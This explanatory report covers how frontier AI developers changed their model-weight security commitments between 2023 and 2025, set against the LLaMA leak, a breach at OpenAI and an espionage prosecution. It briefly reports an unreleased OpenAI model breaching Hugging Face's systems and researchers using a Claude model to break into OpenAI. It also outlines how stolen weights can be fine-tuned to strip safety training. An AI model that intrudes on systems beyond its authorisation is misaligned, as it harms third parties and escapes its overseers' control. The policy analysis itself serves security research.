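# Breaches, espionage cases and warnings before AI developers strengthened the security of their model weights, 2023 to 2025

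## What are model weights, and what would show that an event changed a security promise?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them, and together they determine how the model responds to what a user types. *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a newsletter from the US research organisation RAND, describes them as the numeric variables that represent everything a model has learned. They are stored in one or more files. Many leading developers keep those files secret and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights of some models for anyone to download.

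In 2023 and 2024 the leading developers published new and stronger promises about how they would guard their weights. In the same two years, the weights of a Meta model leaked, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing trade secrets, and employees and outside researchers warned that the industry's security was weak. The promises may have been a response to these events, but the timing alone is not enough to show that they were.

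### What a thief gets from the file

During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its guesses at the next word with the real next word, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the guesses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights contain the result of that spending, so anyone who has a copy does not need to repeat it.

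A thief who has a model's weights needs only two other things to run it, according to RAND. One is computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The other is the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or other secrets out of a developer's systems. The developer still has its own copy, so nothing is visibly missing. It cannot simply store the weights offline, because the machines that serve customers need them to work. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in the memory of those machines, notes that many of them are rented or stand in shared data centres. But the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make unauthorised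 copying easier to spot or block.

Theft also defeats the safeguards. Some of these operate outside the model. The developer filters questions and answers on its own servers, and its staff investigate and ban suspicious accounts. None of this applies when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is stored in the weights, so the thief gets it too, but can undo it by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. Bengio and colleagues describe people doing this to models whose developers had released the weights openly, and they expect stolen weights to carry similar risks. The developer cannot recall or fix the stolen copy.

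As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Both can be true if theft excludes leaks by people who had permission to receive the file, as Bengio and colleagues seem to assume.

### Weights, algorithmic secrets and hardware designs

Besides weights, a developer can lose algorithmic secrets, which are knowledge of how to design and train models. They include the architecture, the recipe for mixing training data, and the adjustments that make a long training run succeed. Someone who obtains them still has to pay for the chips and the training, but gets a better model for the money. Algorithmic secrets are also much harder to guard than weights. RAND observed that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that far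 more employees need to know it than need to read the full weights. One security level in the safety policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, covers attempts to steal "model weights or key algorithmic secrets".

Hardware and data-centre designs include the layout of specialised chips, the network that joins thousands of them, and the software that divides work among them. A rival with these plans could build better machinery for training, but the plans would not give it a model to run.

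Developers also worry about distillation, a kind of copying that involves no break-in. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as collecting a model's outputs and training a different model on them. This doesn't require access to the weights, so a rule about who may open the weight files would not stop it.

These distinctions matter for any claim about cause, because a stricter rule on copying weights is more likely to be a response to a leak of weights than to the theft of a chip design.

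### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A security commitment is any published promise about how a developer will protect its weights and against whom, including promises made in agreements with governments. Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on what safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had such policies by December 2025, eleven of which included measures to protect weights.

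The usual mechanism is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic had to protect such a model well enough to stop most would-be thieves, including organised criminals and corporate spies. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its thresholds, using RAND's five-step scale, which runs from SL1 (stopping amateurs) to SL5 (stopping the most capable states).

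These promises are therefore conditional. A developer can publish a demanding rule years before any of its models reaches the threshold, and until then the rule may require nothing new. Some promises are also stronger than others. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Meta promises protection against hacking only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

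Developers revise their frameworks and usually number the versions. Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of the dates on which each version took effect, starting with 1.0 in September 2023. Readers can compare two versions to see what the company added and between which dates. Later versions are not always stricter. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that one of its security standards does not have to protect against.

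### Promises and practice

A stronger promise may not mean stronger security, because a company may write a rule and apply it badly, or tighten its defences and publish nothing. Outsiders can read the rule but rarely see the defences, partly because, as RAND accepts, developers cannot responsibly disclose everything about how they protect themselves. Critics think the secrecy goes too far. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety work, complained that Google DeepMind's framework contained no detail that would make its security plans credible and no mechanism for holding the company to them.

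Outsiders learn about developers' security only in fragments. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not a capable government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The objection is fair, but it also shows that even specialists have to judge from outside. Evidence that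 an event changed a developer's promise is therefore weak evidence that it changed the developer's actual security.

### Five tests and three grades of link

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. An event cannot have caused a promise that the developer published before learning of the event. A company that keeps a breach quiet may know about it a year or more before its rivals do, so the relevant date can differ between developers. Policies also take time to draft, so a long one published two weeks after an event was probably almost finished when the event occurred.

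Another sign that an event changed a promise is that the promise addresses the weakness the event exposed. If an employee took secret files, for example, a new rule on employee access would fit, but a new filter on what customers may ask would not.

Developers sometimes cite a source in the text. Magic, a company that builds coding models, wrote in its policy that it based its security measures on RAND's recommendations, and Google DeepMind also names the RAND framework. Developers also give reasons for their revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog, in which the company explains, for example, that it tested models less often from October 2024 because the old three-month schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. A company has legal and commercial reasons not to name its own breach in a public document, so a missing citation is only weak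 evidence that a breach did not influence the policy.

People who took part in a decision may explain why they acted in interviews, in court or in company announcements. For example, Anthropic (2026) published a post about its thinking when it released version 3.0. These accounts are useful evidence, but motives can bias them. A company wants to look far-sighted, and a former employee who left on bad terms may want to make it look careless.

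The hardest question to answer is whether the developer would probably have made the promise without the event. This can't be observed directly, but three kinds of evidence would weaken the case that the event was necessary: plans the developer had already announced, pressure from governments, and rivals that made the same promise without suffering anything similar.

The answers lead to three grades of link:

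- A **documented link** exists when the commitment's own text, or its authors, name the event or warning as a source or reason.
- A **reported link** exists when a credible outside account, but not the developer, attributes the change to the event.
- A **timing-only link** exists when the change followed the event and nothing else connects them. A good fit makes such a link more plausible but does not raise its grade.

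The grades rank the strength of the evidence connecting an event to a security promise, not how much the event mattered. For example, a developer may cite a source that only confirmed its existing plans.

In an invented example, a developer called Northgate discovers in April that a contractor has copied the weights of its best model to a private drive. It tells nobody outside the company. In September it publishes version 2 of its safety framework, which adds a rule that two employees must approve any copying of weights and another that the company will harden its offices against foreign intelligence services. The framework cites a security guide that a standards institute published the year before, but doesn't mention the contractor. In October a newspaper reports the copying, and a former Northgate engineer tells the reporter that the incident led to the two-person rule.

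Northgate knew of the copying five months before it published version 2, so the incident could have influenced it. The two-person rule fits the incident because it might well have stopped the contractor, but hardening the offices against foreign spies does not. The guide therefore has a documented link to version 2, and the incident has a reported link to the two-person rule and a timing-only link to the rule about spies. But the guide already recommended the two-person rule, and a rival, Calder, had adopted it in August, when Calder could not have known about the contractor. Northgate would probably have adopted the rule eventually, and the incident at most made it do so sooner. If the engineer had kept quiet, the link to the two-person rule would be timing-only, even though the facts inside Northgate would be the same.

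### Timeline, February 2023 to February 2025

| Date | Event or commitment |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Meta announces LLaMA and offers the weights to approved researchers |
| 3 March 2023 | A user of the forum 4chan posts a link to the LLaMA weights |
| Early 2023 | A hacker gains access to OpenAI's internal messaging system |
| April 2023 | OpenAI executives tell employees about the breach |
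| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including one on protecting unreleased weights |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic puts version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect |
| October 2023 | RAND publishes its interim report on securing model weights |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
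| 6 March 2024 | US prosecutors unseal the indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer |
| 3 May 2024 | OpenAI publishes six proposed security measures for advanced AI |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| 30 May 2024 | RAND announces its final report on securing model weights |
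| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness* |
| 4 July 2024 | The *New York Times* reports the 2023 breach at OpenAI |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic puts version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework |
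| 4 February 2025 | US prosecutors add charges of economic espionage against Ding |

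## What did developers promise about protecting weights, and how did the promises change?

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House to guard their unreleased weights about as well as their best trade secrets. By April 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy that tied the strength of protection to the danger a model posed. The later promises are longer and more precise, and in many respects stricter, but some parts got weaker. Anthropic dropped a promise about governments in the revision that added detail on staffing, audits and monitoring, and Google DeepMind's second framework uses softer language about stopping work than its first.

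### The promise to the White House, July 2023

One of the voluntary commitments of 21 July 2023 dealt with weights. According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, each company agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", to give access only to people whose jobs required it, and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats that was as strong as the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets. Another legal summary, Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), includes a promise to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks.

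The clause was easy to meet for a company with poor security, because the standard was the company's own existing practice. It named no attacker that the companies had to stop, and the word "unreleased" left a company free to publish a model's weights whenever it liked. Anthropic and OpenAI still referred back to the clause in their later policies, sometimes in nearly the same words.

US officials were already worried about theft. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* links the clause to warnings that China or another adversary might try to steal leading companies' models. Those warnings came from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and others.

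### Two-party control

Four days after the White House announcement, Anthropic published a more specific proposal, *Frontier Model Security* (2023). The company argued that developers of advanced AI needed two-party control, a rule that nobody can reach a critical system alone. It compared the rule to a vault that opens only when two people turn two keys.

In practice, an engineer who needs to work on a machine that holds weights has no standing access to it and must request access, giving a business reason. A coworker reviews the request and approves or refuses it. Approved access lasts for a limited time, after which the engineer must ask again.

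The rule hinders an employee who tries to copy the weights alone, or an outside hacker who has stolen one employee's password, because neither can get access until a second person agrees. It does much less against two insiders working together, or when a busy coworker approves every request without reading it. An attacker may also be able to break the software that enforces the rule.

Anthropic wanted the rule to apply to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy leading models, which covers much more than the weight files. It pointed out that large technology companies already worked this way and argued that small AI companies could too. It also recommended two existing standards for secure software development, which together let a company trace a model in use back to whoever built it. It suggested that the US government make such practices a condition of its contracts with AI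 companies.

The company argued that advanced models might in future upset the economic and military balance between countries, so developers had to secure them to "levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". It mentioned no incident, but admitted that security is easy to neglect when everything is going well.

Anthropic made only a loose promise in the post. It wrote that it was implementing two-party control but gave no completion date. Still, it could hardly have worked out the proposal in the four days after the White House announcement, so it was probably planning stricter access rules before then.

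### Anthropic names the attackers, September 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic changed the form of the promise by specifying which attackers it meant to stop, depending on the model. The policy sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

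Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. Anthropic did not think that merely possessing such a model created a significant risk of catastrophe, so it justified ASL-2 security mainly by its earlier commitments and the value of the weights as intellectual property. The measures were meant to stop opportunistic attackers and included strict rules on copying weights within the company network, storage only on approved systems, and monitoring for distillation. Anthropic said the list covered everything it had promised the White House and more.

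ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Its security goal was that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states "cannot steal them without significant expense". In a footnote, the company excluded about ten groups from the non-state category because they had a state's resources or backing.

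The ASL-3 measures were fairly concrete:

- Employees would work with weights through managed interfaces and would not download them.
- The programme against insider threats would require multi-party controls, the same idea as two-party control.
- A dedicated team would attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and decoy systems would help catch intruders.
- Only people who needed to know would learn the training techniques and the settings of training runs. This protected algorithmic secrets as well as weights.

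This was much stricter than the July clause, at least on paper. Anthropic had to have the measures in place before training an ASL-3 model, and it expected this requirement to start constraining it within a year or two. It also sketched an ASL-4, at which theft would be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with the help of many employees and the model itself. The company called this a guess and did not commit to it.

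One weakness of the ASL-3 promise is that Anthropic gave no figure for "significant expense." A sum that is significant to a criminal gang may be trivial to an intelligence service, so an outsider could not have told whether the company had met the goal.

Anthropic said it adopted the security rules because someone who stole a dangerous model could use it to cause a catastrophe, but it did not name any breach. It thought a thief could almost certainly remove the safety training for less than 1% of what the original training cost. Anthropic credited the design of the policy to METR and to government proposals, and it took the security measures from a then-unpublished RAND report.

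### OpenAI's statements, October and December 2023

Before it held an international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). The replies contained little new on security. Anthropic's reply, *Security controls including securing model weights*, is a few sentences long and refers readers to the July post.

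In its reply dated 26 October, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to its partner Microsoft. It also listed outside audits, tests in which hired experts tried to break in, and rewards of $200 to $20,000 for people who reported flaws. It wrote that it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", repeating the White House clause with "continuing" added. These were all descriptions of existing practice, but OpenAI also announced that it was writing a fuller policy.

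That policy, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), came out on 18 December. OpenAI (2023) committed to rating its models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would rate each model both with and without safeguards. The rating without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the weights, which is sensible because a thief can remove the safeguards.

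OpenAI had to harden its security by the time a model without safeguards reached "high" in any of the four areas. The hardening had to be "designed to prevent our mitigations and controls from being circumvented via exfiltration". A model that let someone with an introductory biology course create a biological threat would count as "high". OpenAI recognised that hardening takes time, so it planned to forecast when models would reach "high" and start early.

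This rule was stronger than the October statement because it set a trigger and a deadline and also covered algorithmic secrets. But OpenAI kept more discretion than Anthropic had. It didn't specify what class of attacker the security had to defeat. The words "This might require" introduced its list of measures, such as restricting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. OpenAI's own security team would decide whether the controls were good enough.

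OpenAI justified the framework by saying that research on catastrophic risks had fallen behind and that the framework was one more way to meet the July commitments. It also acknowledged other organisations' scaling policies. It did not mention the intrusion into its internal messaging system, which its executives had known about since at least April.

### Research plans and a menu of levels, May and June 2024

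OpenAI returned to the subject on 3 May 2024 with *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which contained its strongest language on attackers up to that point. The company described AI as a target for "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" and said it defended against them every day. It didn't use the word "states", but very likely meant them.

The post proposed six measures. The most technical was to extend encryption to the chips that run models. Ordinarily a company must decrypt the weights before a chip can use them, and an intruder in the surrounding computer may be able to copy them at that point. Under the proposal the weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip. The chip would first prove by cryptography that it was genuine and authorised, and only then could it decrypt them. Someone who stole the file from storage would have something unreadable.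 The other proposals were:

- separating the most sensitive systems from the internet and from other customers of the same cloud provider
- tighter physical security in data centres, including two-person rules and perhaps remote switches that could wipe data
- audits designed for AI companies
- using AI to spot attacks
- continued research, including attempts to defeat these same measures

OpenAI did not commit to having any of these measures in place by a given date. It wrote that they would need research and investment, and that the success of encryption on AI chips was "far from given". The post shows what OpenAI thought it would eventually need, but it is little evidence of stronger security in 2024.

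A month later, on 5 June, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described protections the company already had. Researchers who wanted access to stored weights needed approval from more than one person, and their access expired unless someone renewed it. The approval rule was essentially the two-party control that Anthropic had recommended the previous summer. The research systems could also send data only to approved internet addresses, which makes it harder to get a very large file out. OpenAI allowed exceptions where research required them, with other safeguards to compensate.

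The June post is more useful than the May one, but it is hard to use as evidence that the 2023 intrusion led to the approval rule. OpenAI did not say when it introduced the rule, so it may have done so before the intrusion.

On 17 May, between the two OpenAI posts, Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of present models. The framework set out five levels of protection for weights (Google DeepMind, 2024).

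| Level | Name | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | Normal industry practice, such as multi-factor login, basic access limits and security tests |
| 1 | Controlled access | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, locked-down storage, and a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge |
| 2 | Lockdown of unilateral access | People outside the core research team can't reach raw weights on their own, except for a business need |
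| 3 | High-trust developer environments | Those who still have such access must use hardened workstations that log more of what they do |
| 4 | Advanced protection | In general no human can reach the weights, even with a colleague's approval, and models run on dedicated hardware with encryption built in |

The company equated its level 3 roughly with RAND's level 4, and its level 4 roughly with RAND's level 5, which is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. The top levels of this table therefore require more than anything Anthropic had promised for ASL-3. The middle of the table is less demanding, since level 2 still lets members of the core research team open raw weights alone, which two-party control would prevent.

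Google DeepMind listed security levels and, separately, capability thresholds for biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research, but left matching them for later. A reader in May 2024 could not tell whether a model that helped amateurs make biological weapons would get level 1 or level 4. The company described the framework as exploratory and aimed to put it into effect by early 2025.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development if a model reached a warning point before the right security was ready, or add other procedures to keep the model from crossing the capability threshold without that security. The framework called for protecting weights because anyone who has them may be able to remove the model's safeguards. It cited no incident as a reason, although US prosecutors had unsealed charges against a former Google engineer ten weeks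 before its publication.

### Anthropic's second version, October 2024

Version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, is the clearest example of a revision that strengthened some commitments and weakened others.

| Matter | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| States, at ASL-3 | Theft must cost them significant expense | In scope only if they use broad, untargeted methods |
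| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | Not counted among the non-state attackers | Out of scope |
| Multi-party control, at ASL-3 | In the policy | In a separate plan that is not binding |
| Distillation, at ASL-2 | Monitoring for it | Commitment removed |
| Security staff, at ASL-3 | "Funding for substantial capacity" | Roughly 5 to 10% of employees |
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training, and consider deleting a model that has already passed the level | Use equivalent interim measures, and delete the weights if those are impossible |

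Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now listed the attackers it had to stop at ASL-3, including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. It had to map how each might reach the weights and show how it blocked them. It also had to plan audits, with independent checks of its risk assessment and tests by well-known outside hackers. About once a year, a third party would check whether the company had followed its main procedures. Version 1.0 contained nothing as measurable as the staffing figure.

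The promises about governments loosened the most. Under version 1.0, a government that targeted Anthropic was supposed to face significant expense in stealing ASL-3 weights. Version 2.0 put "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" out of scope at ASL-3. It still covered state programmes that attack many organisations with standard methods, but a government that badly wants the weights of one company's best model will probably target that company.

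Anthropic's stated reason was that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. It seems to have reasoned that a model that helps an undergraduate make a chemical weapon adds little for a state that already employs chemists. That argument is fair for a state's own weapons programme, but it is less convincing if the state's copy later leaks or the state passes it to an ally or a militia, which Anthropic did not discuss. The company did expect to need protection against state-level theft for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

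How much was lost is debatable. The old promise was so vague that Anthropic could have claimed to meet it with almost any serious security programme, and defences that stop organised crime also make theft harder for a spy agency. The company's real protection against states may therefore not have changed. But the revision removed a stated goal, and the changelog understates this by describing it as having "clarified" which attackers were in scope.

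In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to multi-party controls, among other measures, at ASL-3. In version 2.0 it replaced most such specifics with general requirements, explaining that it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. It moved the details to a web page of plans, which described a process in which an employee who wants access to weights must confirm the request with a hardware device, justify it and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic called these plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. The change may have made no difference to employees, but it left fewer specific commitments to which anyone could hold the company.

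Anthropic also changed when the rules applied. It decided that early signs of self-replication did not require ASL-3, so they no longer triggered it automatically, but a new threshold for AI research did. The company also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 1.0 had allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency.

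Anthropic cited the lessons of the first year as its reason for the whole revision. The instances it listed of falling short of version 1.0 all concerned model testing rather than security, such as finishing an evaluation three days late and running tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company dropped the distillation commitment because models at ASL-2 had not reached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic did not mention the intrusion at OpenAI or the charges against the Google engineer, though both were public by then.

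Version 2.1, in March 2025, made smaller changes. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and gave more detail on which thresholds would require protection beyond ASL-3.

### Google DeepMind assigns the levels, February 2025

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced "stronger security protocols" on 4 February 2025. Version 2.0 of the framework filled the gap by recommending a security level for each threshold at which someone could misuse a model. It also replaced Google DeepMind's own five levels with RAND's (Google DeepMind, 2025).

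| What the model can do | Recommended level | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Help a poorly resourced attacker towards a mass-casualty weapon | SL2 | A leak would be very damaging, but such attackers are unlikely to be able to steal weights |
| Drastically cut the cost of cyberattacks on weakly defended organisations | SL2 | Defences may improve as well, and stricter security would slow innovation |
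| Cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less | SL2 | The same |
| Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate | SL3 | A thief could use the model to build stronger ones |
| Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | SL4 | Theft could be catastrophic if no defence exists |

Having a level for each threshold is stricter than having none, but the levels are lower than the 2024 table might have led a reader to expect. No threshold gets SL5, so none calls for the strongest protections in that table. A model that helps with mass-casualty weapons gets SL2, one step above the level that stops amateurs, while every level above the status quo in version 1.0 corresponded to RAND's level 3 or higher. The company did not lower its standard for weapons, because it had never set one before.

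Anthropic answered nearly the same question differently. Its policy put such models under ASL-3, which covered theft by organised criminals and corporate spies. Google DeepMind based its answer on the attackers the model would help most, who are probably too weak to steal it. Anthropic's list of attackers is safer here, because a capable group could steal the weights and publish them, which would give the weaker attackers the model anyway.

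Google DeepMind qualified its commitments in several ways. It presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, and it adopted RAND's principles without the concrete measures RAND had listed. It might adjust a level if similar models were already widely available and had done no clear harm, or if it judged that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. The company also weakened its rule for cases where protections were not ready in time. In version 1.0 it would pause work or take other steps to keep an unprotected model below the threshold, while in version 2.0 its response "may involve" a halt.

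Google DeepMind attributed the changes to wider research and to the need to balance security against access and innovation. It also described security as a collective-action problem, and in the framework it called its recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. This argument has some merit, since a thief will go to the weakest company, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. Google DeepMind later released version 3.0 of the framework in September 2025, and in April 2026 it added what Google DeepMind (2025) describes as tracked capability levels.

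### OpenAI's second framework, April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, reduced the four risk levels to two, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the lower levels had little practical effect, since every model was at least Low and OpenAI was willing to release Medium ones. Its author still regrets losing them as a way to compare models.

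According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another LessWrong post, a High rating triggers security controls in each of the three main areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. The threshold is therefore much the same as in 2023, but it covers a narrower range of risks because persuasion is no longer a main area. In 2023, a model whose only danger was persuasion would have required hardened security.

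The framework was incomplete because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, according to the same post. In the 2023 version, the company had committed to stop developing any model that remained at Critical after safeguards, except to make it safer.

Some researchers doubt that the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework binds the company to anything. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) sorted its provisions by whether they allow, refuse, demand, encourage or discourage an action, and gave their conclusion as the paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Part of this weakness dates from the 2023 version, which also left final decisions to OpenAI's chief executive or a person the chief executive chose, though the board could reverse them.

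### The reasons the developers gave

The developers' security policies and posts described here run from Anthropic's post of July 2023 to Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, and all of them came after the LLaMA leak. None cites a breach, a leak or a prosecution as a reason for a security promise.

The reasons developers gave were mostly about the future. Models were getting more capable, so a stolen one would do more harm, and the technology was becoming more valuable to governments. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* says the duty to strengthen security grows as the models advance. The companies also cited outside research and promises they had already made to governments. Some phrases could be veiled references to real events. "Insider threats," for example, fits the case of the Google engineer, but the White House commitments used the phrase eight months before prosecutors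 unsealed that case, so its later use doesn't prove that developers were alluding to it.

OpenAI went further and implied that it had not needed any event to prompt it to invest in security. In a report on its commitments dated 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had started doing so "years before ChatGPT". If so, at least some of its protections predate the 2023 intrusion. But the statement is very general, and a company that had suffered an intrusion had a strong incentive to make it.

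OpenAI chose to stay silent about the 2023 intrusion into its own messaging system, and it could revise its policies for more than a year without the public knowing about the intrusion. In August 2026, by contrast, it announced changes to its safety practices after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after it found that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI would have found it hard to keep the Hugging Face breach quiet because the victim was another company.

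## How did Meta's LLaMA weights leak, and did other developers react?

In March 2023, someone posted the LLaMA weights on the internet, a week after Meta had begun sending them to approved researchers. The leak became public knowledge within days, unlike the intrusion at OpenAI that year, so every developer could have known of it before making the promises that began in July. The leak could therefore have influenced all of them, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that it did, and Meta offered its next model to everyone.

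### From an application form to 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a set of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company was sharing them because large models took so much computing power to train and run that few researchers could study them. To prevent misuse, Meta licensed the models only for noncommercial research and said it would decide on access case by case. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply through a link in the research paper.

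Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* noted that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft kept their newest models private and let people use them only over the internet. Meta instead sent the model files to approved researchers, so each had a complete copy that only the licence barred them from passing on.

On 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous forum, posted a torrent of the weights. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. According to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

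Someone also tried to add the torrent link to Meta's page for the LLaMA code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes this as a pull request, an edit that outsiders can suggest and the owner can refuse, so it isn't evidence that anyone had broken into Meta's account.

The best evidence about the leaker comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posted an interview transcript under the name shawwn (2023). Presser started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found the download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked and downloaded the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. Presser told other people about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes setting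 up his own copy on a storage service that did not charge for downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people used it.

Presser concluded that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records. This is reasonable, but he was guessing at how Meta's approval system worked. The leaker might have lied on the application or taken the link from a researcher who had applied honestly. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

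### Meta's response and what people built

A Meta spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The company also sent takedown requests. In one to GitHub, it described a user's copy as an unauthorised distribution of Meta's property. Such requests could remove copies from particular websites, but not from people's own computers.

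The leaked model continued whatever text a user gave it, and Meta had not tuned it to converse like a chatbot. It had few built-in safeguards, so the application form had been the main safeguard.

Running the model took some skill and, for the largest version, expensive hardware. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint on its use. For at least some versions, that constraint soon weakened. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (simonw, 2023) that someone had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, by 12 March, nine days after the torrent appeared.

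The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* lists Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant among the models that developers outside Meta built by training LLaMA to follow instructions. Stanford University, which made Alpaca, had received the weights with Meta's permission, according to VentureBeat. Some of the new models would probably have appeared without the leak, though fewer people could have run them at home.

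### Why stricter internal controls would not have helped

Meta itself sent the weights outside the company, so the failure was in how it chose the recipients and what it let them do. There is no public evidence that anyone broke into Meta's systems or that an employee took the files.

Accounts differ on how carefully Meta checked applicants. Presser believed the company was choosing them by hand, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 319* (2023) that the weights had gone to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address", the domain American universities use. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit users who said Meta had given them access without much questioning. None of these people could see the approval records, but the speed of the leak fits loose screening better than careful selection.

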